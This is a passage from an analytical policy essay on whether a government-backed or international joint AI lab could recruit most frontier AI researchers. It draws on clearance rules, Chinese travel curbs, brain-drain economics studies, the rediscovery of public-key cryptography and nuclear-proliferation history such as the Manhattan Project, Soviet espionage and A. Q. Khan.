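A government-backed lab would bring obstacles that companies mostly avoid. LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes them in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the US government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. Even fast-track hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret clearance usually adds several months, and the highest clearances can take over a year. Only US citizens can get clearances, which rules out a large share of the AI experts in America. Rules on past drug use exclude or discourage others, particularly in Silicon Valley.

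An international lab could write its own rules, as CERN did. CERN's users come from institutes in rival and even hostile countries, including 75 users from Israel and 18 from Iran. But CERN has few secrets to protect. If a joint lab held model weights that could help someone build a weapon, its members would want to vet the staff, and some would object to particular nationalities.

The loss could be large because the field is so international. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 39% of respondents earned their first degree in Asia, but only 12% worked there. Kiorri reports that 57% of AI professionals in Europe did their undergraduate degrees elsewhere. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, but a lab that excluded, say, Chinese nationals would turn away many people who already live and work in its member states. If those people also lost their company jobs to the lab's monopoly,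 China would be an obvious place for them to go.

Shares are a less obvious problem. LawAI notes that US conflict-of-interest rules can require government staff to give up stock or options in companies affected by their work. For a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic, that could mean giving up most of her wealth. A joint lab that competed with the companies, or helped to regulate them, would have good reason to impose a similar rule. Governments could avoid this by merging the companies into the lab and buying out the shares, though this might make many staff rich enough to retire.

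A high p would also be much more plausible at the start for a merged lab than for a new institution that had to recruit from scratch. Belfield's worries about windowless rooms and questions about staff members' private lives would still apply, and these conditions would affect thousands of people who had never chosen to work for a government.

### States that don't let researchers leave

A joint lab can't hire people whose governments keep them at home. China has gone furthest in restricting travel. In 2025 the authorities reportedly told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, they had begun to require some key people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The authorities choose people by their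 importance to the country as well as their seniority. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but applying them to private companies was unusual.

In September the government went further and began requiring the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that new rules, in effect since 15 September, also let officials stop citizens from leaving if they break regulations on technology imports and exports. People who do something illegal abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. Much of the reporting relies on anonymous officials or insiders, and it isn't clear how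 many researchers the limits affect.

If China stayed out of the joint lab, these controls would cap p, however good the lab's offers were. Walsh thinks Chinese researchers who go home may now be making "one way journeys". That could help a joint lab a little, because some of those abroad may decide not to go back. Engineers who want an international career may also leave China earlier, before the government considers them important. The lab would then recruit promising beginners, while the people who already knew how to train a frontier model would remain in China.

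Even if China joined the lab, its government could still choose which scientists to send, keep the best for its own projects, and call the others home when it liked. A researcher whose spouse and children needed permission to leave the country would find it hard to refuse.

Other members might want to copy these controls to stop their own experts from joining a breakaway programme. The controls would probably do more than a job offer to stop someone determined to leave. But a democracy that took away its researchers' passports could no longer claim that they were free to choose where to work.

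### Non-compete clauses

A milder way to keep people is to limit what they can do after they leave. MAGIC's staff would sign non-compete clauses. Fortune (2025) lists "strict noncompetes" among the ways AI companies have tried to keep elite researchers, but they haven't stopped people from moving. The same report cites SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the other way round, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic.

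Non-compete clauses depend on local courts to enforce them, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally refuses to. The members of a joint lab could agree to enforce its contracts in all their countries, which would stop a former employee from openly joining a company in any of them. But a breakaway programme in a non-member state would not be bound by that agreement, and its government might gladly ignore the clause. The clause would therefore be weakest against the programmes that the lab's founders feared most, unless a court in a member state could put pressure on the researcher through property or family there.

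A long non-compete clause could also reduce p by deterring researchers from joining. Someone who joins a company today can leave for another, but someone who joined the joint lab under such a clause might have to give up her profession if she disliked the job. The lab could make this less of a deterrent by paying people during the months or years when they couldn't work on frontier AI. Because methods in the field go out of date quickly, even a fairly short paid break would make a former employee less useful to a breakaway programme, provided she was willing to wait.

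## What happens to those who lose their best scientists

Even if a joint lab hired and kept most of the leading AI researchers, it would leave their students and less famous colleagues behind. A breakaway programme would have to recruit from those people and whoever joined the field later. The staffing condition includes these newcomers as R but not their ability, and people who learn without the experts may learn less. Economists have studied several sudden losses of leading scientists. Among these, the dismissals in Nazi Germany best support the brain drain argument.

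### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933, about two months after taking power, the Nazis passed a law to expel Jews and the "politically unreliable" from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed about 15% of their researchers. Some departments lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody. Because officials chose people by ancestry and politics rather than ability, economists can compare these departments and be fairly confident that the losses caused the differences they find.

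Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, followed all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. In 1933 and 1934, the universities dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors (18%), who had produced 47% of all the professors' recent work, weighted by citations. Göttingen, one of the two leading departments, lost ten of its 17 professors.

Students' careers suffered when their professors were dismissed. When the average quality of a department's professors fell by one standard deviation, its students became 13 percentage points less likely to publish their thesis in a top journal and 10 points less likely ever to become full professors. Overall, 24% of students published in a top journal and 19% became full professors. Students had few ways to make up for the loss, because most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once and the universities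 could not quickly fill most of the empty posts.

The established scientists who stayed did much better. In *Peer effects in science* (2011), Waldinger found no sign that losing colleagues in the same department, even very good ones, reduced the productivity of physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs. In an earlier draft (2008), however, he reported that losing an average recent co-author cut a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. This result deserves less weight because it isn't in the final version's abstract.

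Departments as a whole did not recover. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded. If the colleagues who stayed were as productive as before, something else must have caused the lasting damage. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, attribute it to hiring, because the departments that had lost good scientists went on to appoint worse ones.

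A joint lab might therefore do little harm to the skilled people it failed to hire, but more to the people they trained and recruited. This supports the idea that experienced leaders are the scarce resource. German mathematics lost nearly half its influential work along with less than a fifth of its professors, which suggests a lab could do a lot of damage without hiring everyone.

But the students in Waldinger's study still finished their doctorates. Many lost the chance of an outstanding academic career, but a breakaway programme could manage with a large number of competent people if it had a few leaders. The dismissed professors also left the country, and their students could not follow their teaching online. AI students today can learn a great deal from published papers and open-weight models, though not how to carry out a very large training run. However, a joint lab that hired 90%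 of the world's experts would cause a far larger loss than any Waldinger could measure, and nobody knows whether the harm would grow in proportion.

### What 26 chemists did for America

Moser and colleagues studied how the dismissals affected the United States, which took in some of the scientists. German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers between 1933 and 1941, and 26 of the 93 found work in the United States. The study compares American inventors' patents from 1920 to 1970 in two groups of technical fields: 60 in which these émigrés held patents, and 106 in which only other German-speaking chemists did.

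After 1933, American patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to other fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues also made an estimate based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933. That estimate was higher, at 71%. The effect shrank most when they allowed for trends already under way in each field, so its exact size is uncertain.

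The increase came from the many people whom a small number of émigré experts drew into their fields. Most of these newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 fields before. Established American inventors did not become more productive.

This is bad for a joint lab that loses even a few people, because defectors who attract others raise R as well as L. But the process was slow, and the émigrés' co-inventors became active mainly after 1940. America also had a large chemical industry and many universities that could use what the newcomers knew. A small state with one secret programme would have fewer people for defectors to inspire, and it could hardly advertise the chance to work with the defectors. It might also have too few chips for everyone. Moser and colleagues cite Borjas and Doran, who found that established American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived,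 possibly because they had to compete for journal space and other resources.

People also tend to follow those they know. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) found that dismissed academics were more likely to emigrate if they had more ties to colleagues who had left Germany in 1933 or 1934. A joint lab could recruit well-connected people first so that their colleagues follow, but a breakaway programme could also use its first defectors to attract people they know.

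### Why Germany did not get the bomb

If the dismissals had such lasting effects, they might explain the best-known failure of German wartime science, the nuclear programme. Germany began military research on uranium in 1939, only months after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin and before the United States had a serious programme. By April 1945 the German scientists had still not built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

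The loss of talent mattered. Lise Meitner, who had worked with Hahn for three decades, had fled Berlin before the discovery, and she and her nephew Otto Frisch explained it from Sweden. In 1940 Frisch and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, calculated in Birmingham that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of the right kind of uranium. The true figure is much higher, but their estimate persuaded the British government that a bomb was feasible. If they had still been working in Germany, they might have persuaded the German government instead.

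The German reactor is a less clear case. In 1941 Walther Bothe's measurements suggested that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful, probably because his sample was impure. The Germans turned to heavy water, which they could get in quantity only from a plant in Norway that saboteurs and bombers later attacked. In America, Leo Szilard, an émigré from Berlin, realised that impurities were the problem and pushed manufacturers to make purer graphite. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, also identified the impurities, but the army apparently thought that purifying enough graphite would be too expensive, so the loss of Szilard may not explain Germany's choice of heavy water.

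Money and priorities probably explain more of Germany's failure to build a bomb than the loss of scientists does. Germany still had Hahn, Bothe and Werner Heisenberg, and an army report of February 1942 estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive material, which was about right. The army nevertheless decided that the work could not affect the war soon enough and gave up control of most of it. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the scientists that June and was surprised by how little money they asked for. The American project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much, and could hardly have built comparable factories while fighting on several fronts under Allied bombing.

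Nobody can know how Germany's bomb programme would have fared if the dismissed scientists had stayed. They would have given it a better chance of understanding early on what a bomb required, and perhaps of convincing the people who controlled the money, but they would not have supplied the factories. The dismissals may have mattered more because they helped the other side, since several émigrés were central to the American project. The lesson for a joint lab is limited, because a programme without money, equipment or political support could fail whether or not the lab had hired away its best scientists.

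### When a star scientist dies

Germany in the 1930s was unusual in many ways, so evidence from calmer places is useful. Economists have found some by studying the deaths of eminent American medical researchers. Each death removes one leading scientist from a field, and its timing has little to do with how the field was developing.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 star scientists who died suddenly while still active. They matched the stars' co-authors with similar scientists whose own star collaborators had lived. After a star died, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover.

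The co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas. Their output fell more if they worked on topics closely related to the star's, and more if the star's papers had been highly cited. If the star's main value had been influence, output should also have fallen more among co-authors whose star had good connections to the main funding agency, but it did not. Still, a loss of 5–8% would barely slow a breakaway programme. The study covers established academics in American medical schools rather than students, and each star had on average 47 co-authors, many of whom presumably relied on other people too.

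A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), looked beyond the co-authors. It covered a larger group of 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, some after long illnesses. The study used software that compares the content of papers to identify 3,076 narrow fields in which these scientists had worked, then compared each field with similar ones whose stars had survived.

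After star scientists died, their collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers, while other scientists published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, so the smaller percentage rise among other scientists more than made up for the loss. Total output rose by about 5%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Within five years of a death, the extra papers from other scientists had fully replaced the missing ones from collaborators.

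The people who filled the gap mostly came from other fields, not from among the star's rivals. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found little sign that living stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep these people out. Newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. They were less likely to enter where the star's former collaborators were a close-knit group or had a say over funding and publication.

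If the best researchers left the open field for the joint lab, other people might see an opportunity and move in. R would then rise because the lab had succeeded in recruiting. The newcomers might also bring methods that the lab had overlooked, which would make it harder for inspectors to know what to look for. The brain drain argument tends to leave out these newcomers because it treats the people outside the lab as those who remain after it has recruited.

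Unlike the scientists in the study, who had died, a researcher who joins a joint lab could keep publishing. If she did, now with more compute than anyone else, she might deter newcomers even more than before. If the lab kept her results secret, she would largely disappear from public science, which is closer to what happened in the study. Secrecy would keep her discoveries from outsiders but could encourage some of them to take her place.

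Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where the equipment costs so much that a few huge teams do most of the work. Training frontier models is increasingly like this, but a small group can often test a new algorithm on a modest number of chips. The lab's recruitment would therefore be less likely to draw outsiders into building large models than into research on methods that need less compute, and such methods would weaken limits on compute.

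### AI professors who left for industry

The most direct evidence on AI comes from research on departing professors. *Measurement in AI Policy* cites its estimate of 13% fewer future entrepreneurs for a one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors. In a later draft of that research, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) put the fall at nearly 5% for the same increase.

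Gofman and Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities, wholly or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. They also looked at 504 graduates of 84 universities who had founded AI companies. The same increase in departures also reduced the early funding these companies raised by 20%, or $1.66 million on average.

The researchers think the students had learned less about AI. Professors who left before the students enrolled did more harm than those who left afterwards and had time to teach them something. Founders of other kinds of software company were unaffected, so the universities were probably not in general decline. The universities that lost professors also attracted no fewer of the doctoral students who won prestigious AI fellowships.

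These findings agree with Waldinger's about German students, but the effect is modest. Founding a company is also a poor measure of the ability to train a frontier model. Gofman and Jin would not have counted a student who learned less but still became a good engineer at someone else's company.

At Google and Facebook, the professors also trained younger colleagues by working with them, and some of those colleagues later left to found or join other labs. A joint lab would train its junior staff in the same way. The universities' loss is therefore a guide to how a breakaway programme's recruits might suffer if it could hire only new graduates, but it is less useful for judging a programme that could hire people who had spent five years at the lab.

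### Jobs that draw people into the field

The number of people who want to enter the field depends on what they can earn as well as on who is left to teach or inspire them. If a joint lab offered thousands of secure, well-paid jobs, more people might study AI in the hope of getting one, and the lab would not hire them all.

Economists who study migration describe a similar effect, "brain gain", in which the chance of a job abroad leads more people to train. If enough of them stay, the country can end up with more skilled people than before. In many poorer and smaller countries, 10–50% of highly skilled people such as scientists, engineers and doctors emigrate, according to *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a review in *Science* by Batista, Han and colleagues (2025). David McKenzie, who co-wrote the review, says in the World Bank's *How does high-skilled emigration affect countries of origin?*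 that much of the earlier debate relied on anecdotes and theory, whereas the review gathers studies that can separate cause from coincidence.

The Philippines gained nurses overall when American demand for them rose, even though some emigrated. Abarcar and Theoharides (2024), in *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*, studied changes in American visa policy that altered how many foreign nurses could work in the United States, for reasons unrelated to Philippine colleges. When demand rose, the colleges opened more nursing programmes and many more students enrolled. For every nurse who emigrated, nine additional nurses qualified. A smaller share of candidates passed the licensing exam, so average quality fell. The new nurses had switched from other subjects, according to a 2021 draft of the paper.

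The same thing could happen to a joint lab. In the original example, the lab has hired 9,000 of the world's 10,000 qualified people, and the breakaway programme would find the 150 it needs if there were 2,000 more outsiders. Suppose 200 of the lab's staff retire each year and the lab replaces them with newly qualified people. If k people qualify for each one it hires, the number of outsiders grows by 200 × (k − 1) a year.

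| People who qualify for each one hired (k) | Outsiders added each year | Years until the programme has 150 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | never |
| 1.5 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 |
| 3 | 400 | 5 |
| 9 | 1,600 | just over 1 |

The last row uses the ratio from the Philippines. At that ratio, the number of outsiders would also return to 10,000 in under six years, as many as if the lab had never existed. The programme would have to wait longer for candidates if many of the people the lab turned away weren't good enough to be useful. If only a quarter were, it would need five years to get its 150 candidates at a ratio of nine. But people who had trained for years and then failed to get in might be more willing than others to consider the programme's offer, which would shorten the wait.

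A ratio of nine is probably far too high for frontier AI. In an article for the research firm Mathematica, Theoharides cautions that the result may not hold in places where colleges cannot expand to meet demand. Universities have been able to teach more people machine learning, but a joint lab with a legal monopoly would control nearly all the places where people could gain experience of large training runs. Its popularity would produce many graduates with a good general education in AI and few with frontier experience. Those graduates would be very useful to a programme that already had experienced leaders, but a programme without such leaders would still have to find them.

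The comparison also depends on whether the lab replaces AI companies or competes with them. These companies already offer researchers enormous pay, which must attract people into the field. A lab that took over the companies and paid less might reduce the number of students who chose AI, while one that competed with them would add to demand and draw more people in. High pay helps recruit existing experts (p) but also increases the number of future outsiders (R), so a lab that wanted to limit R might do better to pay proven leaders very well and beginners only moderately.

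LISER's *Brain drain or brain gain* (2025), a policy brief from a Luxembourg research institute, notes that skilled migrants can also create links that bring their home countries foreign investment and trade. Governments usually welcome those links, but the founders of a joint lab would worry that its foreign staff might share the lab's research with colleagues at home.

### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

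All these studies measure people or their papers. It also matters how long a joint lab could keep its discoveries to itself if most of the experts worked there in secret. Cryptography is a useful precedent because government agencies employed many of the leading specialists in the 1960s and early 1970s and published almost nothing.

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. Anyone can use a published key to encode a message, but only the person who holds the matching private key can read it. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas in secret. Academics in the United States independently rediscovered them within a few years.

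| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A practical system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way for two people to agree on a key in public | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

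GCHQ did not reveal its priority until 1997. By then the academics' versions protected much of the traffic on the internet.

Experience mattered less than one might expect. Cocks was a young mathematician who had joined GCHQ only a couple of months before he found his solution. Ralph Merkle, who independently proposed another way to agree on a key in public, was a student at Berkeley. The academics came mostly from computer science and electrical engineering, and had a reason to work on the problem because computer networks would soon make it important for businesses. They resemble the outsiders who enter a medical field after its star dies. Hiring every established cryptographer in 1970 would probably not have prevented the discovery.

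Cryptographers in the 1970s needed little more than paper and a modest computer to show that public-key encryption could work. Some advances in AI are like that, but others can only be shown to work with a large number of chips, and outsiders without those chips could take much longer to find them. GCHQ also made little use of its discovery, so outsiders had no working product from which to infer that a solution existed. A joint lab that released impressive models would give rivals that hint, even if it kept the method secret.

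Famous cases of rediscovery may also lead us to underestimate how long secrets last. IBM researchers knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking codes by studying how small changes in a message affect its encrypted form. They kept it quiet at the request of the US National Security Agency, which already knew it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it only around 1990, about 16 years later. There may be other secret methods that outsiders have not found yet.

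For AI, gaps of a few years or less seem more likely while thousands of people at different companies and universities work on the same problems. The gaps would probably grow if the joint lab employed most of those people, or if testing a new idea required a cluster that only the lab had. Even a two-year gap might be useful to a lab that kept making discoveries, because outsiders would still be finding its old ones.

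## What people took away from earlier joint projects

Outsiders took two to six years to rediscover what GCHQ's mathematicians already knew, whereas a researcher who left a joint lab for a breakaway programme could bring its methods on the first day. The staffing condition counts these defectors as L, but their number is a poor measure of their value. Nuclear history is the best guide, because several countries ran laboratories together and some of the scientists later helped build another country's bomb.

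### Britain and France after the Manhattan Project

The closest precedent for a joint lab with dangerous secrets is the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs. Britain already had a bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, it agreed to merge the two projects, and it sent over many of its best scientists. About 35 members of the British mission worked in Berkeley on enriching uranium with powerful magnets, with full access to the process. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, British mission members worked in most divisions and four led groups, but the Americans kept them out of plutonium chemistry and metallurgy.

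In September 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating after the war. But Congress ended the sharing with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the British had to rely on what their scientists remembered. In January 1947 a small group of ministers decided to build a British bomb. William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested the weapon in Australia in October 1952. It was a plutonium bomb much like the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

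Penney and his colleagues knew which design worked and had seen how a weapons laboratory ran, which must have saved them much trial and error. They still had to build reactors and work out how to produce plutonium, knowledge the Americans had kept from them. Britain had excellent nuclear physicists before the war, so it would probably have built a bomb eventually without Los Alamos. Even with its experience there, Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union, which had spies' reports but no team of Los Alamos veterans, and which had given its project far more money and people.

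France benefited from a different joint project, the Montreal Laboratory, which Britain and Canada set up at the end of 1942 to design nuclear reactors. Several French scientists who had fled the German invasion joined its staff, which grew to more than 300, about half of them Canadian. The Americans agreed to share data from their research reactors but nothing about plutonium or the reactors that produced it, so the laboratory's chemists worked out their own way to extract plutonium.

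One of those chemists was Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had trained at Marie Curie's institute in Paris. After the war he joined France's new atomic energy commission, along with Jules Guéron and Lew Kowarski. Kowarski had led the construction of Canada's first reactor, and in 1948 he started up France's first. Goldschmidt's team extracted the first French plutonium a year later.

France did not test a bomb until 1960. French governments were slow to commit to one, and the Montreal Laboratory had never designed weapons, so its veterans had a head start on only part of the work. But for that part, three or four people seem to have been enough to pass on years of experience. In the invented example, a breakaway programme needs 100 defectors to make up its numbers. Three or four people would barely change L, but they could train many of the others.

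### What the spies saved

Some people passed secrets to the Soviet Union while still working on the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British mission, worked on uranium enrichment in New York and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. In 1945 he gave his Soviet contacts a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist at Los Alamos, separately passed on information, so Soviet scientists could compare the two accounts. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal Laboratory, gave the Soviets reports and small samples of uranium.

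The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb in August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it one to two years. Able Soviet physicists checked much of the stolen information by repeating the work. The country also had to find uranium and build the factories, and espionage helped less with that.

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes the stolen blueprints as explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, and reports that some scientists think tacit knowledge is even more important. For example, engineers in Iran had plenty of information about centrifuges but could not understand why so many of the machines destroyed themselves. Technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, and tiny amounts of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a part that spins at least 60,000 times a minute. Anyone who had worked in a centrifuge plant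 could have told them to wear gloves, but the engineers found the answer by trial and error, which Carrigan thinks probably took only weeks.

Saving one or two years by stealing methods would matter more in AI than it did in the Soviet nuclear programme if the compute needed for the same result keeps falling by two-thirds each year. A programme that stole methods a year before it could have found them itself would need a third of the compute, and one that stole them two years early would need about a ninth.

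The staffing condition does not cover this kind of loss. Fuchs returned to Britain and worked at its atomic research centre until his arrest in 1950, and he never joined the Soviet project's staff. A joint lab could likewise keep all its staff (L = 0) and still leak its best methods to a breakaway programme.

### Chinese physicists at Dubna

Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist who had worked at the Montreal Laboratory, defected to the Soviet Union in 1950 and spent the rest of his career at Dubna, a town north of Moscow. There is no firm evidence that he worked on weapons. In 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies turned the research centre at Dubna into the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an eastern counterpart to CERN. China was a founding member. The institute studied particle physics and had no part in designing bombs.

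Wang Ganchang, one of China's leading physicists, became a deputy director of the institute at Dubna and led a team that discovered a new antiparticle. He returned to China at the end of 1960, and within months the government asked him to work on nuclear weapons. He agreed, took a false name and disappeared from public science for 17 years. Zhou Guangzhao, a younger theorist at the institute, also went home and joined the weapons programme in 1961. China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964.

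Both men gained several years of experience in advanced physics research at Dubna, but China's weapons scientists had also trained elsewhere. Wang had earned his doctorate in Berlin in the 1930s under Lise Meitner, and other leaders of the programme had studied in France, Britain or the United States. The Soviet government had also helped China's weapons programme directly until relations between the two countries broke down. Hymans cites research by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, who found that Soviet technicians did not share much of their know-how. Even this direct help was therefore less important than many people have claimed, and particle physics at Dubna probably mattered less than that.

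The Chinese government could call its physicists home from Dubna when it needed them. Hymans thinks it is worth testing whether nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union led fewer scientists to emigrate than cooperation with the West did. A joint AI lab with Chinese members might face the same difficulty as Dubna. Even if the lab taught nothing about weapons, a government could reassign returning researchers to a secret programme.

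### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

One employee of a subcontractor did much more direct damage to Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a doctorate from Belgium, took a job in 1972 at an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He was not supposed to see the most sensitive designs, but the firm let him visit the enrichment plant at Almelo and, in 1974, had him help translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge.

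That year India exploded its first nuclear device, and Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and details of the companies that supplied the parts. The government soon gave him his own enrichment laboratory. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium, and in 1998 it tested its first bombs.

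Pakistan might have built a bomb without Khan. It was already looking into enrichment, and most of the countries in Kemp's study of centrifuges developed them without outside help. Scientists at Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, a rival to Khan's organisation, did much of the work on the bomb itself. But Khan gave the country a tested centrifuge design and a list of firms that could make the parts its own workshops could not. This probably saved several years, though nobody can measure the saving because no similar country tried without a spy.

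The greater harm came later, when Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya got little from it and left crates unopened, but Iran built a large enrichment programme from the same family of designs. One defector had thus supplied several states. The staffing condition uses a separate L for each breakaway programme, so a former employee who sold advice from abroad could help many of them without being counted as a recruit to any.

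### Two ways home from CERN

Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led Iraq's nuclear project in the 1980s, had also worked in a joint laboratory. He studied physics in Britain, earned a doctorate at Birmingham and did particle physics research, including at CERN, before returning to Iraq in the mid-1970s.

After the Israeli attack of 1981, Jafar's team concentrated on enriching uranium with magnets, the method that British scientists had helped to develop in Berkeley. The method uses magnets to steer beams of charged particles, as an accelerator laboratory such as CERN does, so Jafar's experience there was probably useful. But the United States had published a great deal about the method after the war, so he seems to have brought Iraq suitable skills rather than secrets. Iraq never made enough progress with the method to build a bomb.

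Those skills may have helped Iraq pursue enrichment, a route to a bomb that few people were watching. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) cites a 1983 CIA report that found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq. The agency thought Iraq's chances of a bomb by the 1990s depended heavily on whether it could buy a large reactor from abroad, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead built up its enrichment technology largely in secret.

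Yugoslavia lost some of its scientists to CERN. The United States had arranged for the country to join the laboratory as a founding member. According to Hymans, Vladimir Glaser, a gifted theorist from the nuclear institute in Zagreb, took a permanent post at CERN in 1957. When Yugoslavia withdrew in 1961, mainly over money, its government also complained about citizens who did not want to return.

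Most of the 440 Yugoslav scientists who trained abroad during the 1950s went home, but many of the most talented stayed in the West. Hymans thinks many of those who returned had not been good enough to get a job there. Some of those still abroad would have liked to return, but noticed that colleagues with foreign training rarely got leading posts. In 1974 Tito, Yugoslavia's leader, ordered his scientists to start a weapons project. It lasted until 1987 and achieved almost nothing, though bad management did more harm than the loss of talent.

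If a joint AI lab could offer permanent jobs to its best visitors, those who left might similarly be the weaker ones. That would reduce the value of L without reducing the number. Job offers would not keep everyone. Dragoslav Popović went to Norway in 1952 and published a measurement of a property of uranium-235, the kind of uranium used in bombs. The nuclear powers had tried to keep that measurement secret. His hosts offered him a permanent job, but he went back to Yugoslavia.

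### Do countries that get help seek the bomb?

Carrigan thinks people like Jafar are typical. She argues that successful nuclear states almost always relied on their own citizens, many of whom had trained abroad and come home, and almost never recruited foreigners for important work. South Africa sent five of its laboratory heads to Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one, J. W. de Villiers, later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. If AI follows the same pattern, a breakaway state would be more likely to get experienced leaders by sending its own people to the joint lab than by luring away other countries' citizens.

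Her evidence comes mostly from countries that built a bomb or made serious progress towards one. Yugoslavia also sent young scientists abroad but gained much less from it. Researchers can only learn whether training and other help make a bomb more likely by comparing countries that received help with those that did not.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s Technical Cooperation programme, which supports peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The programme is the most widely available source of nuclear assistance, but earlier research had overlooked it. According to Miller's summary, Brown and Kaplow found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if the agency had helped them with the fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and dealing with it after use. The same processes can produce material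 for bombs.

This link covers only one kind of technical aid, not all contact between scientists, and it doesn't prove that the aid made anyone want a bomb. A government that already wanted one would have good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle. Politics also affects who gets the agency's aid. Countries that disagree with the United States tend to receive more while they sit on the agency's board or after they make concessions on nuclear controls, and these countries may differ from others in how much they want a bomb.

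Hymans contrasts three other studies that disagree about how much nuclear assistance matters. Matthew Kroenig argues that only sensitive help, such as equipment for extracting plutonium from used fuel, makes weapons more likely. Matthew Fuhrmann thinks ordinary civil cooperation does too. Philipp Bleek's models support neither claim, and in some of them countries that received civil help were less likely to get the bomb. Sensitive help also has little effect on whether a country acquires weapons if researchers take fuller account of how powerful the country was to begin with, which weakens Kroenig's finding.

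Miller gives the broadest reply, although he studied nuclear power stations rather than training. He used yearly records of the world's countries from 1954 to 2000 to see which started weapons programmes.

| Country's situation in a given year | Yearly records | Chance of starting a weapons programme the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
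| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |

The 0.17% represents one case and the 0.51% represents four, so neither comparison means much on its own. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, six of which allowed for differences such as wealth and industrial capacity. None showed a clear link between nuclear power and the pursuit of weapons, and in seven the estimated effect was slightly negative. Among countries that pursued a bomb, four of the nine with a nuclear power programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one.

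With so few cases, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. In one model that controlled for wealth and industry, countries with reactors operating or under construction had 40% higher odds of seeking a bomb, but this difference could be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

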